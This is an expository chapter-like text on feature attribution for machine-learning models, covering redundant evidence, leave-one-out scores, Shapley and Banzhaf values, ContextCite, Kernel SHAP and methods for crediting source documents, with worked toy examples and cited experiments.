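With one extra forward pass, the analyst can check a chosen pair of features for this problem by removing both at once and comparing the fall in the output with the sum of their individual scores. The output falls by 1 for both min(1, x1 + x2) and x1 × x2, but the scores sum to 0 for the first, which indicates overlap, and to 2 for the second, which indicates that the inputs work together. Checking every pair among 196 image patches would take 19,110 extra passes and could still miss an overlap, because removing any two of three features changes nothing if any one of them is enough for the output.

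## Redundant evidence

Evidence is redundant when the model can get the same information from more than one place in the input. A press release might give a sales figure in its headline, repeat it in the second paragraph and print it again in a table. Redundancy depends on where the information appears, so the figure is redundant even if the model uses only the headline.

Suppose k features are exact copies of one another, and the output is 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise. With two copies, this is the toy function min(1, x1 + x2). The output changes only when all the copies are removed, so if k is at least 2, every leave-one-out score is zero.

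Measuring interactions between pairs doesn't solve this. With five copies, the interaction term is 1 for each copy alone, −1 for each pair, 1 for each set of three, −1 for each set of four and 1 for the full set. One copy belongs to four pairs, six sets of three, four sets of four and the full set, so its score is 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0. Stopping at pairs would give 1 − 4 = −3.

When a real prompt repeats a fact, the leave-one-out score of each copy is seldom exactly zero. Suppose a response has probability 0.02 with no copy of the fact in the prompt, 0.33 with two copies and 0.34 with three. Removing one of the three copies lowers the log-probability by 0.03, and removing all three lowers it by 2.83. The three leave-one-out scores add up to about 3% of the effect of removing all the copies.

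### Two causes, each enough

Philosophers of causation call this problem overdetermination. In a typical example, two soldiers fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. David Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, held that one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and that a chain of such dependences links a cause to its effect. The death doesn't depend on either shot, so it is hard to count either shot as a cause under this theory. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinion about the right answer. Jonathan Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argued that each shot is a cause in its own right.

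In a related case, called preemption, the second soldier would have fired if the first hadn't, but stands down as soon as the first one fires. The death still doesn't depend on the first shot, yet almost everyone agrees that the first shot caused it. Lewis could explain this through the steps between the shot and the death. Once the bullet is in the air and the other soldier has stood down, the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the shot.

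If a language model's prompt contains two copies of a fact, the model might combine them, as in overdetermination, or use one with the other as a backup, as in preemption. In both cases, each copy has a leave-one-out score of zero. By Lewis's reasoning, an analyst has to examine the steps inside the network to tell the two cases apart.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) later extended the test to count an event as a cause if, roughly, the outcome would depend on it under some suitable change to the circumstances, such as the other gun jamming. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) scored each cause as 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. Each of k copies gets 1/k, because the analyst must first remove the other k − 1. For x1 × x2, each input gets 1, because no other change is needed. This credits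 copies sensibly, but finding m can mean trying many groups of removals.

### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three properties of an answer drawn from a document. Region necessity is whether removing one region changes the answer. Fact dependence is whether removing every region that states the supporting fact changes it. Source attribution is which of those regions the model read. Leave-one-out measures region necessity. If two regions state the same fact and either can replace the other, no combination of removals can show which one the model read, because the results are the same in both cases.

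One study examined 420 questions from two benchmarks to find out how common copies of the evidence are. Both benchmarks use documents with text, tables and charts, and mark where the evidence for each answer is. In one document from MMLongBench-Doc, the marked evidence was a chart on page 7, but the same value also appeared in the text of that page and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34. A region counted as a strict copy only if it gave the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" did not count as a strict copy of 33%.

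Of the 154 MMLongBench-Doc test questions to which the analysis applied, 30 (19.5%) had a strict copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence. In 16 of the 30, a copy took a different form from the original, usually a sentence that restated a chart. In a larger pool that included the questions used to develop the procedure, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had copies, compared with 1 of 24 about tutorial slides.

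The true rate may be higher. A language model, Claude, annotated the benchmark's questions, and two people then independently checked 30 of them. They confirmed all 15 that Claude had marked as having copies, but both found copies in 2 of the 15 it had marked as having none. Correcting for this raises the estimate to at least 30%, though two questions are a weak basis for a correction.

### Masking one region and masking every copy

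Yuan and colleagues then tested four models on six-page prompts. In 56 prompts, another page contained a copy of the marked evidence. Another 98 prompts were controls, in which a text search had found the key number or phrase only in the marked region. The team covered the evidence with grey boxes for the three models that read page images, and replaced the lines with a placeholder for the text model, Qwen3-4B.

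The next table covers the prompts with copies, and only those that each model answered correctly when nothing was masked.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Survived masking of the marked region | Survived masking of every copy | Survived the single mask but not the full one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
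| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

The answers in the last column depended on the fact, but masking only the marked region did not change them. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the loss of visible text doesn't explain the result. For the text model, masking only the copies left 76% of answers correct, the same share as masking only the marked region.

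With 25 to 32 answers per model, the percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL is 37% to 75%. But every model's interval lies above 22%, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

The masks also had to pass a validity check set in advance. After masking, at most 20% of a model's correct control answers could remain correct, excluding controls it could answer without the document. The masks passed for Qwen2.5-VL (14.0%) and the text model (11.6%), but failed narrowly for InternVL3 (20.4%) and clearly for GPT-6.1 (28.4%).

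The team read the surviving controls and found that the fact was often still in the prompt, for example in a picture that the text search could not read. This was true of 8 of InternVL3's 11 survivors and 14 of GPT-6.1's 19. The team arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, but it is reasonable. It implies that the table, if anything, understates the effect, because an answer that survives through an undetected copy survives both masks and so can't add to the last column.

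Every prompt in the experiment contained a copy, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general. If a fifth of questions have a copy and a single mask gives a misleading score for about half of those, very roughly one question in ten is affected when the whole document is in the prompt.

The mistake could lead a system to withhold correct answers. EVICT masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked region, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers where a copy was present, compared with 16% for controls. Yuan and colleagues could not confirm the effect with the model's own citations, because most of the regions it cited did not contain the fact.

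### Dividing credit among copies

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which estimates scores from many random removals, on the text model with the same prompts. When a copy was present, the highest-ranked marked passage came 13th on average, compared with about 3rd in the controls, and its score was about a third as high. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as that of the single passage in a control. The total was therefore about right, but someone who looked only at the top few passages could easily miss the fact.

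According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), duplication can also inflate the total credit, because each extra copy gives the method another removal that might have an effect. The same paper describes cases in which almost all the credit moves to the user's question. The model can still answer when any one passage is removed, but not when the question is removed, so the question scores high even though it contains none of the evidence.

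### Finding the copies automatically

If an analyst knows where all the copies are, removing them together takes only one extra forward pass, but finding them is difficult. Yuan and colleagues automated the search with a model that reads both text and images.

1. The model reads the region under test and writes down the fact it provides, with the key numbers or phrases.
2. A text search collects other passages that might state the same fact.
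3. The model checks whether each of these passages establishes the fact by itself.
4. The analyst masks the original region and every passage that passed the check.

For Qwen2.5-VL, the automatic method lowered the share of surviving answers from 86.2% to 37.9%. Masking every text block that contained a known copy lowered it to 24.1%, so the automatic method achieved 78% of the possible reduction (48.3 of 62.1 points). It achieved about the same percentage for the other two models in this comparison. Masking the same amount of unrelated text in addition to the marked region changed survival by less than 5 points.

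A cruder method, masking every passage that contained a key number or phrase, lowered survival even further. But it masked about three times as much text, and only 27% of the extra passages were copies, compared with 61% for the checked method. A number such as 41% can appear many times in a report with different meanings. The checked method still missed many copies. In a test on whole documents, it found about 55% of the pages that held one, below the team's 70% target.

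### Memory as a backup

A fact that a model learned in training can also make a passage redundant, and an analyst can't mask that fact by editing the prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes an experiment that deliberately creates this redundancy by further training three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. The researchers then asked the models questions with six passages in the prompt, three from that collection and three based on documents outside it.

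Four attribution methods were run on each model before and after the extra training. Agreement between the two sets of rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top passages carry most of the weight. Scores based on the log-probability of the response, including leave-one-out scores, generally fell after the training.

Leave-one-out measures how necessary a passage is to the model's answer. Once the model has learned a fact and can answer without the passage, the passage is less necessary, so its lower score is correct for the new model. The researchers consider the change a failure because the passage still supports the answer. Further training also changes a model in other ways, so some of the disagreement in rankings may be unrelated to the facts it learned.

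The study also tested its rule for assigning low-scoring passages to the model's memory. The best method labelled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This result also needs care because the correct labels record only which collection a passage came from. A model can use a passage in its prompt even if the same text was in its training data.

The experiment also found redundancy between passages before any extra training. For Qwen3-32B, the passage that a fast version of leave-one-out ranked highest recovered 56% of the accuracy improvement from having all six when used alone, but removing it from the full prompt lost only 7%. The other passages, or the model's existing knowledge, could largely replace it.

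Abbas and colleagues tested more directly where an answer came from by putting false numbers into the passages. They compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a method correctly orders one answer from memory and one from the passages. Methods that score whole passages, including leave-one-out, averaged 0.59 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 random removals per answer, reached only 0.51 on the one model tested, so removing many groups was no better than removing one passage at a time.

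The best methods had an average AUROC of 0.79. They removed all the passages and measured how the model's predictions changed at the disputed number alone. This prevents copies in other passages from masking the effect, but the model can still produce the number from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC of one of these methods fell from 0.78 to 0.65 when tested only on facts the model could produce without the passages. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method detects what the model knew, not what it used.

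Copies also misled the researchers. Their first version of the test changed the number in the text of each passage but not in its title, so an article titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give a false year in its text while the true one remained in the title. Depending on the model, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question for between 31% and 95% of the answers they first attributed to memory. Correcting this roughly halved their estimates of how often models answered from memory.

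Replacing a fact with a false one can reveal more than deleting it, because the passages and the model's memory then lead to different answers. In principle, an analyst could also give two copies of a fact in a prompt different false values, and the answer would suggest which copy the model followed. However, the model may handle a prompt that contradicts itself differently from one that repeats itself. The size of the change matters even with a single false value. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years.

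### Several ways to recognise an image

Image classifiers can often reach the same answer from different parts of a picture. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each image into 49 patches and searched for sets of patches that were enough on their own to keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence. They counted a set only if no smaller part of it met that threshold. For 80% of ImageNet validation images, they found such a set with ten patches or fewer.

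Some images had two or more such sets with no patch in common. Removing any one patch from these images leaves at least one set complete, so the network should keep at least 90% of its confidence, unless the patches outside that set count against the answer. If they don't, no patch in the image can have a leave-one-out score above 10% of the original confidence, even though a few patches are enough to identify the object.

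It is unclear how common such images are. Shitole and colleagues report an average of nearly two separate sets per image, but their breakdown shows only one set for 79% of images and more than one for about 18%, which implies an average closer to 1.2. More images have more than one set if the sets may share one patch.

Photographs with several objects of the same kind are an obvious example of redundant evidence. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), the smallest sufficient region found in pictures such as a basket of strawberries contained one or a few of the objects. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) includes an image where the highlighted region and everything outside it each produce the correct prediction. A test that deletes the highlighted region would wrongly penalize the explanation because the prediction would stay correct.

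Networks differ in how they respond to missing patches. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) repeated the search on 5,000 images with thirteen networks and found an average of 7 to 13 sufficient sets per image, many of which could overlap. The paper calls a network disjunctive if it can rely on any of several small sets but quickly loses confidence when a set is incomplete. It calls a network compositional if its confidence depends on many patches and drops only a little when one is missing.

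Researchers removed patches from the sufficient sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original confidence. The transformer Swin-T averaged 7,268 such sets per image, and the convolutional network ResNet-50 averaged 297. Much of the difference came from how a network rescales values between layers. Switching from layer normalisation to batch normalisation cut the number by about 80%.

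A low occlusion score can therefore have different explanations in different networks. The patch may belong to a set that has a complete substitute if the network is disjunctive, or may make only a small contribution if it is compositional. Occlusion scores should be easier to add up in a compositional network, since its behaviour is closer to a sum.

A single heatmap can't show these alternatives. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a user study in which people tried to predict how a network would respond when part of an image was hidden. Ordinary heatmaps did not significantly improve their predictions. A diagram showing several sufficient sets, and what happened when patches were missing from them, raised accuracy from 57% to 86%.

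### Layers that compensate

Part of a network can also change its behaviour when another part is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, with prompts asking for simple facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Each layer of such a model adds its result to a running total from which the model computes its output, so one can measure a layer's direct contribution to the answer during a normal run and compare it with the effect of removing the layer.

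McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer usually had a smaller effect on the answer's score than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lose whatever they needed from it. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on unrelated prompts, layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer. Suppose the two layers normally contribute 3 and 1 to the answer's score, and removing the first raises the second's contribution to 3. The total falls from 4 to 3, so removal gives the first layer an attribution score of 1, although it directly contributed 3.

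This model compensated for removed layers even though it was trained without randomly switching off parts of the network, which might cause backups to develop. The compensation must therefore have another origin. It was also incomplete, because removing a layer still lowered the answer's score on average.

Some of the recovery occurred because certain late layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, reduced it less when an earlier layer was missing. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour in normal runs. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Removing a layer in these models therefore also removes some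 of the correction that would have followed it.

These studies removed layers rather than words or passages, so they don't show how much compensation affects ordinary leave-one-out scores. Compensation may occur there too, because removing a word changes the output of early layers, and later layers can respond to that change. If so, a leave-one-out score would still correctly measure the total effect of removing the word, but it would understate how much the word contributed in the original run.

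### Removing features in groups

Removing every copy of a fact at once reveals its influence, so one remedy is to remove features in groups. The number of groups grows very quickly with group size, as the next table shows for 100 features and a model that completes ten forward passes per second.

| Features removed together | Number of groups | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 seconds |
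| 2 | 4,950 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 161,700 | 4.5 hours |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 87 days |

If a fact appears five times in the input, its effect shows only when all five copies are removed together. Larger groups are also harder to interpret, because any group that includes one indispensable feature will lower the output, whatever else is in it. The analyst therefore has to look for the smallest groups that have an effect. Removing more features also makes the input less like the training data.

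The analyst can often find exact copies with less computation by starting with all features removed and restoring one at a time. This takes one forward pass per feature however many copies there are, and each copy restores the output by itself. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses a similar test on models that take images and text as input, providing each source of evidence separately to find out which questions the model can answer from either source alone and which require both.

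Restoring features one at a time fails if the repeated fact is useful only in combination with another. Suppose two documents name a prize winner, a third gives the winner's birthplace, and the question is where the winner was born. The output is min(1, x1 + x2) × x3, where each x is 1 if that document is present and 0 if it is not. Removing either of the first two documents changes nothing, because the other still names the winner. Restoring either alone also changes nothing, because the birthplace is missing. Removing both together lowers the output from 1 to 0, which shows that the answer depends on them.

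Delta debugging, which programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program fail, offers a more efficient search. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to units inside image classifiers. The algorithm splits the units into two halves and switches one off. If the prediction stays the same, it discards that half and continues with the rest. If switching off either half changes the prediction, it tries smaller groups. It stops when switching off any one of the remaining units would change the prediction. The number of tests for M units grows in proportion to M log M in favourable cases and M² in the worst case, far more slowly than the number of possible groups.

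However, delta debugging finds only one sufficient set, even if there are several. Suppose units 2 and 6 of eight are copies, and either is enough for the prediction. The algorithm first switches off units 1 to 4, and the prediction stays the same because unit 6 is still on. It therefore discards unit 2 and eventually reports only unit 6. If it had switched off units 5 to 8 first, it would have reported unit 2. An analyst could switch off unit 6 and run the search again to find unit 2, then keep switching off each set found until the prediction fails. This would still miss any alternative that shares a unit with a set already found.

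With random groups, the analyst doesn't have to choose which combinations to test. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026), which explains models that classify moving three-dimensional shapes, notes that altering one region at a time gives too little credit to a part that spans several regions. It therefore also alters random combinations of regions and estimates each region's average effect. The analyst sets the number of runs, which doesn't have to grow with the number of regions. If two regions hold copies of the same evidence and each is altered in half of the runs, the other has no substitute in those runs, so its full effect shows.

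## Shapley values: averaging over many removals

Altering random combinations of features can reveal evidence that leave-one-out misses, but the analyst still has to decide how much weight to give each combination. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) took the weights from cooperative game theory. Kononenko had helped develop the 2008 method that omits one attribute value at a time, and the 2010 paper starts from a case where that method fails.

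Suppose you ask someone who knows logic for the value of "1 OR 1", and they answer 1. If you hide either one of the values, they still answer 1, so each value seems irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this explanation incorrect and trace the error to not observing every subset of the values. If you hide both values, the person can no longer be sure of the answer, so the two values together must have contributed something.

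In the toy example "1 OR 1", the function is min(1, x1 + x2) and the input is (1, 1), so both leave-one-out scores are zero. To divide the credit, Štrumbelj and Kononenko measure the effect of adding a feature to every subset of the other features, including the empty set. They combine these effects with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

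### The formula

For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The second bracket is the effect of adding feature i to S, and the first is the weight of that effect.

Suppose we set every feature to baseline and then restore the features one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the features in S are restored before feature i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when feature i is restored. Leave-one-out uses only the orders in which feature i comes last, which are 1/n of all orders.

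| Order of arrival | Effect of x1 in min(1, x1 + x2) | Effect of x1 in x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x1** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By symmetry, x2 also gets 1/2 for both functions. With only two features, the Shapley value is the average of the leave-one-out score and the effect of restoring the feature alone, so it combines necessity and sufficiency.

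Štrumbelj and Kononenko get 1/8 for each value in "1 OR 1" because they average hidden values over 0 and 1 instead of setting them to 0. With both values hidden, the expected answer is 3/4, so the two values split the remaining 1/4. For "1 AND 1", the expected answer is 1/4, so each value gets 3/8. Shapley values depend on the baseline as much as leave-one-out scores do.

### The four axioms

Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

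Completeness requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅). This is essential for dividing a fixed amount, such as a payment, but it isn't needed to measure the effect of deleting one document.

Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that have the same effect whichever other features are present. This seems right for two copies of a sentence, but less clearly so when one feature causes the other, because an analyst may then want to give the cause more credit.

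The null-feature axiom assigns a score of zero to any feature that never changes the output, whichever other features are present. Few people would object to this, but the axiom places no limit on the scores of features that change the output when added to at least one set of other features.

The linearity axiom requires that when one model's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. An analyst can therefore explain an average of ten models by averaging their ten explanations. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that game theorists have called this axiom less innocent than the others, because the sum of two games often has no particular meaning.

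Without linearity, other formulas are possible. Kumar and colleagues describe one that gives zero to null features and divides the output equally among the others. In the bank's loan example, where the leave-one-out scores were 8, 6 and −5, this rule would give 3 to each feature, including the missed payments that lowered the total. Linearity rules this out because it lets us split the bank's formula into three one-feature formulas, and the other axioms then fix the scores at 8, 6 and −5. In a linear model, Shapley values and leave-one-out scores are therefore the same.

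Leave-one-out satisfies the symmetry, null-feature and linearity axioms in every model, and fails only completeness. On the axioms alone, an analyst has reason to replace it only if the scores need to add up to the output.

### Sharing the interaction terms

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also derive the Shapley value from interaction terms. They argue that an interaction would not exist without every feature involved in it, so all of them are equally responsible for it. Each feature then gets an equal share of every term that includes it:

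Shapley value of feature i = the sum of d(S) / |S| over all sets S that contain i

Leave-one-out uses the same sum without dividing by |S|, so it gives the whole of each term to every member.

| | min(1, x1 + x2) | x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for x1 alone | 1 | 0 |
| Term for both inputs | −1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of x1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |

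In the "study room" classifier, leave-one-out scored the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9, although the output was 5. The Shapley values are 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔, which sum to 5 because they split the three-way term of 2 equally among the three objects.

Sharing credit gives the two toy functions identical scores, so a developer who sees 1/2 for each of two documents can't tell whether deleting one would be harmless or would destroy the answer. The function (x1 + x2)/2, which has no interaction, also gives 1/2 and 1/2. Leave-one-out distinguishes the three functions, with scores of 0, 1 and 1/2.

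Anyone with enough compute to calculate both scores can compare them. A leave-one-out score below the Shapley value means the feature's negative interactions outweigh its positive ones, usually because other features can replace it. A leave-one-out score above the Shapley value means the feature mostly works in combination with others.

### Estimating the values

The exact formula requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features. That means 1,024 forward passes for ten documents, over a million for twenty, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred sentences.

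Sampling avoids most of this work. The analyst restores the features one by one in a random order and records each change in the output. A single order takes about as many passes as leave-one-out and gives one measurement for every feature, so averaging over 100 orders takes roughly 100 times as many passes.

The number of samples needed per feature for a given accuracy depends on how much the feature's effect varies, not on how many features there are. If the output lies between 0 and 1, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that about 65,000 samples per feature are enough, even in the worst case, to get within 0.01 of the true value with 99% probability. In their experiments, about a thousand samples gave fairly small errors. Total computation time still grows with the number of features. For medical records with 279 features, explaining one prediction of one model took more than an hour on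 a laptop of the time.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now one of the most widely used families of attribution methods. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, estimates all the Shapley values together by regression. It removes various sets of features, records the outputs and fits a formula that adds up one number for each feature present. The formula must match the output exactly when all the features are present and when none are. For the other selections, Kernel SHAP minimises the weighted squared error, with the weight

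(n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

With four features, a selection of one or three features has a weight of 1/4, and a selection of two has a weight of 1/8. Selections that are nearly empty or nearly full therefore count most. Lundberg and Lee prove that, with these weights and all possible selections, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, the analyst uses a sample of selections. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, this took fewer model runs than using sampling to estimate each feature's Shapley value separately.

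For both toy functions, the regression's two scores must sum to 1, and the best fit gives each input 1/2. With only one input present, the fitted formula predicts 1/2, while the true output is 1 for min(1, x1 + x2) and 0 for x1 × x2. The prediction is off by 1/2 in both cases, and the scores alone don't show this error.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional replacement, but Kumar and colleagues note that Kernel SHAP draws the missing values without regard to the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two kinds of replacement agree only if the features are independent. Two analysts can therefore report different quantities as "SHAP values" for the same prediction.

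Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in small puzzles. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Leave-one-out would give $1, $0 and $0, because the group would still have earned $4 without the top scorer and $5 without either of the others.

In another puzzle, a sickness score was 5 with a fever or a cough alone but only 2 with both. Each symptom has a Shapley value of 1 but a leave-one-out score of −3, since removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. In both puzzles, people's most common answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with scores from LIME or DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee did not include leave-one-out in the comparison. The task was to divide a fixed output, so the result supports using Shapley values to share credit but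 not to predict the effect of a removal.

### Fitting a formula to random removals

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar regression to attribute a language model's response to sentences in its prompt. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with a probability of 1/2.
2. Record the probability of the original response and convert it to log-odds.
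3. Repeat this for a set number of random deletions, such as 32.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present, and use its weights as the scores.

The regression also uses LASSO, which penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are unknown weights, but with LASSO, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored a context of 98 sentences with only 32 runs. In theory, the number of runs grows in proportion to k × log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that affect the response. Doubling a context from 100 sentences to 200 would need only about 15% more runs if k stayed the same.

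That condition usually held in tests on summaries and answers to questions. The method predicted the effects of removals less accurately when the features were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

The ContextCite paper compares its regression with Kernel SHAP by deleting each method's highest-scoring sources. Deleting ContextCite's choices lowered the response's log-probability more, especially when both methods had few runs. This shows that ContextCite is better at finding influential sources when runs are limited. It doesn't show that ContextCite's scores are closer to the Shapley values, and they aren't meant to be.

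Kernel SHAP weights selections by size, but ContextCite weights them all equally. With unlimited runs and no penalty, its score would be the feature's average effect over all selections of the others, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. In both toy functions, each feature still scores 1/2. But if a fact appears five times and any copy is enough, each copy has a Shapley value of 1/5 and a Banzhaf value of 1/16, because it changes the output only when the other four are absent, which happens in one of their 16 possible selections. The five Banzhaf values sum to 5/16, although adding all five copies raises the output by 1.

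Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They recommend keeping a few random deletions out of the regression and checking whether the formula predicts their effects. This check takes only a few extra passes and can reveal strong interactions even if the analyst doesn't know where they are.

SPEX and ProxySPEX, two algorithms from 2025, also estimate the interactions. They run the model with many combinations of features masked, then look for a small number of terms that together reproduce the outputs. Each term is for a single feature or a group of features. SPEX finds the terms with techniques from signal processing and error-correcting codes. ProxySPEX first fits a set of decision trees to the outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees, so it needs fewer runs of the model. Estimating interactions can distinguish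 the toy functions, because the interaction is negative for min(1, x1 + x2) and positive for x1 × x2. Both algorithms assume that only a few of the possible interactions are large.

### Crediting documents

Search engines that answer questions directly send fewer readers to the pages they draw on, so some researchers want to divide payments among the sources of an answer. Leave-one-out is unsuitable for this because it would assign almost no value to either of two documents with the same valuable content (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*).

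*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) makes Shapley values faster to compute by choosing a convenient function v. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For each key point, the value of a set of sources is the highest rating in the set, and v adds these values across key points. Computing exact Shapley values for a "highest rating" function requires only sorting. If two sources have ratings of 1 and 0.6 for a key point, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better source gets the remaining 0.4, so their Shapley values for that point are 0.7 and 0.3.

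Patel and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions with six candidate sources each. On MuSiQUE, whose questions require combining two facts, the overlap between the top-scoring sources and those that people had marked as relevant was 0.88, where 1 means identical sets. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values by generating and grading a new answer for every selection of sources. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

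On the other two sets of questions, MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the exact calculation did. Patel and colleagues attribute this to unreliable grading. In one case, the grading model gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same thing. Shapley values are calculated from differences between such grades, so errors in the grades affect even an exact calculation.

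MaxShapley saves computation by not deleting sources and rerunning the search model. A high score therefore means that a source supports the answer, not that the model used it. The scores may be a good basis for payment, but they don't explain the model's behaviour. Because MaxShapley values each key point by its highest source rating, two sources together can't make a point worth more than the better one alone. If one source names a prize winner and another gives the winner's birthplace, both get proper credit only if the two facts appear as separate key points.

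Ye and Yoganarasimhan do generate new summaries, but they treat similar documents as one. An exact calculation for eight product reviews takes 255 summaries, one for each non-empty subset. If the reviews form four groups, 15 summaries are enough, and the reviews in each group share its value equally. On Amazon reviews, equal payments differed from the exact Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and payments based on relevance to the query differed by more than 30%. These figures measure only how far each payment rule is from Shapley values, so they aren't independent evidence that Shapley values are fair.

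One practical problem is that a site can raise its share by duplicating its own page. If two sites report the same fact and either is enough for the answer, each gets 1/2. If one of them publishes its page twice and the search engine retrieves both copies, that site's share rises to 2/3.

Shapley values can also show whether a model uses the documents that a search system ranks highly. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, estimate these values with up to ten runs per document. Ten documents therefore take up to 100 runs, compared with 11 for leave-one-out. They found that language models often ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. In some settings, such mismatches affected over 70% of queries.

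### Objections and replies

Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing credit is often a poor way to explain something. They use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which beetles grow unusually long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, Lipton holds that the temperature explains its long wings better than either mutation does, because the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is.

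This is the function min(1, x1 + x2) × x3, with the temperature as x3. Leave-one-out gives the temperature 1 and the mutations 0, which matches Lipton's view. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. A defender of Shapley values can reply that they also rank the temperature first, and that two zeros would mislead a geneticist looking for the genes involved. The disagreement is about the purpose of the explanation, which the axioms can't determine.

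A second objection is that Shapley values depend on how many substitutes the analyst counts. In the beetle example, if there were only one mutation, the mutation and the temperature would each get 1/2. Adding a second, redundant mutation raises the temperature's value to 2/3, although the output and the temperature's role haven't changed. The temperature's leave-one-out score is 1 in both cases.

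Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for conditional replacement when one feature always equals another. They warn that two fairness auditors could reach different figures for the same model if only one of them counts a sensitive feature and its perfect stand-in separately. One proposed remedy uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a feature wholly determined by another gets no credit. This gives up symmetry and requires the analyst to know what causes what.

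Shapley values also depend much more on unusual inputs than leave-one-out scores do. The formula gives every possible number of present features the same total weight, so on average about half of the features are missing. For an image of 196 patches, that means removing about 98 on average, whereas leave-one-out removes only one at a time. When half of each image was blacked out, the ResNet that Jain and colleagues tested predicted labels such as "crossword puzzle". Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about such inputs, so its behaviour on them has little to do with the prediction being explained.

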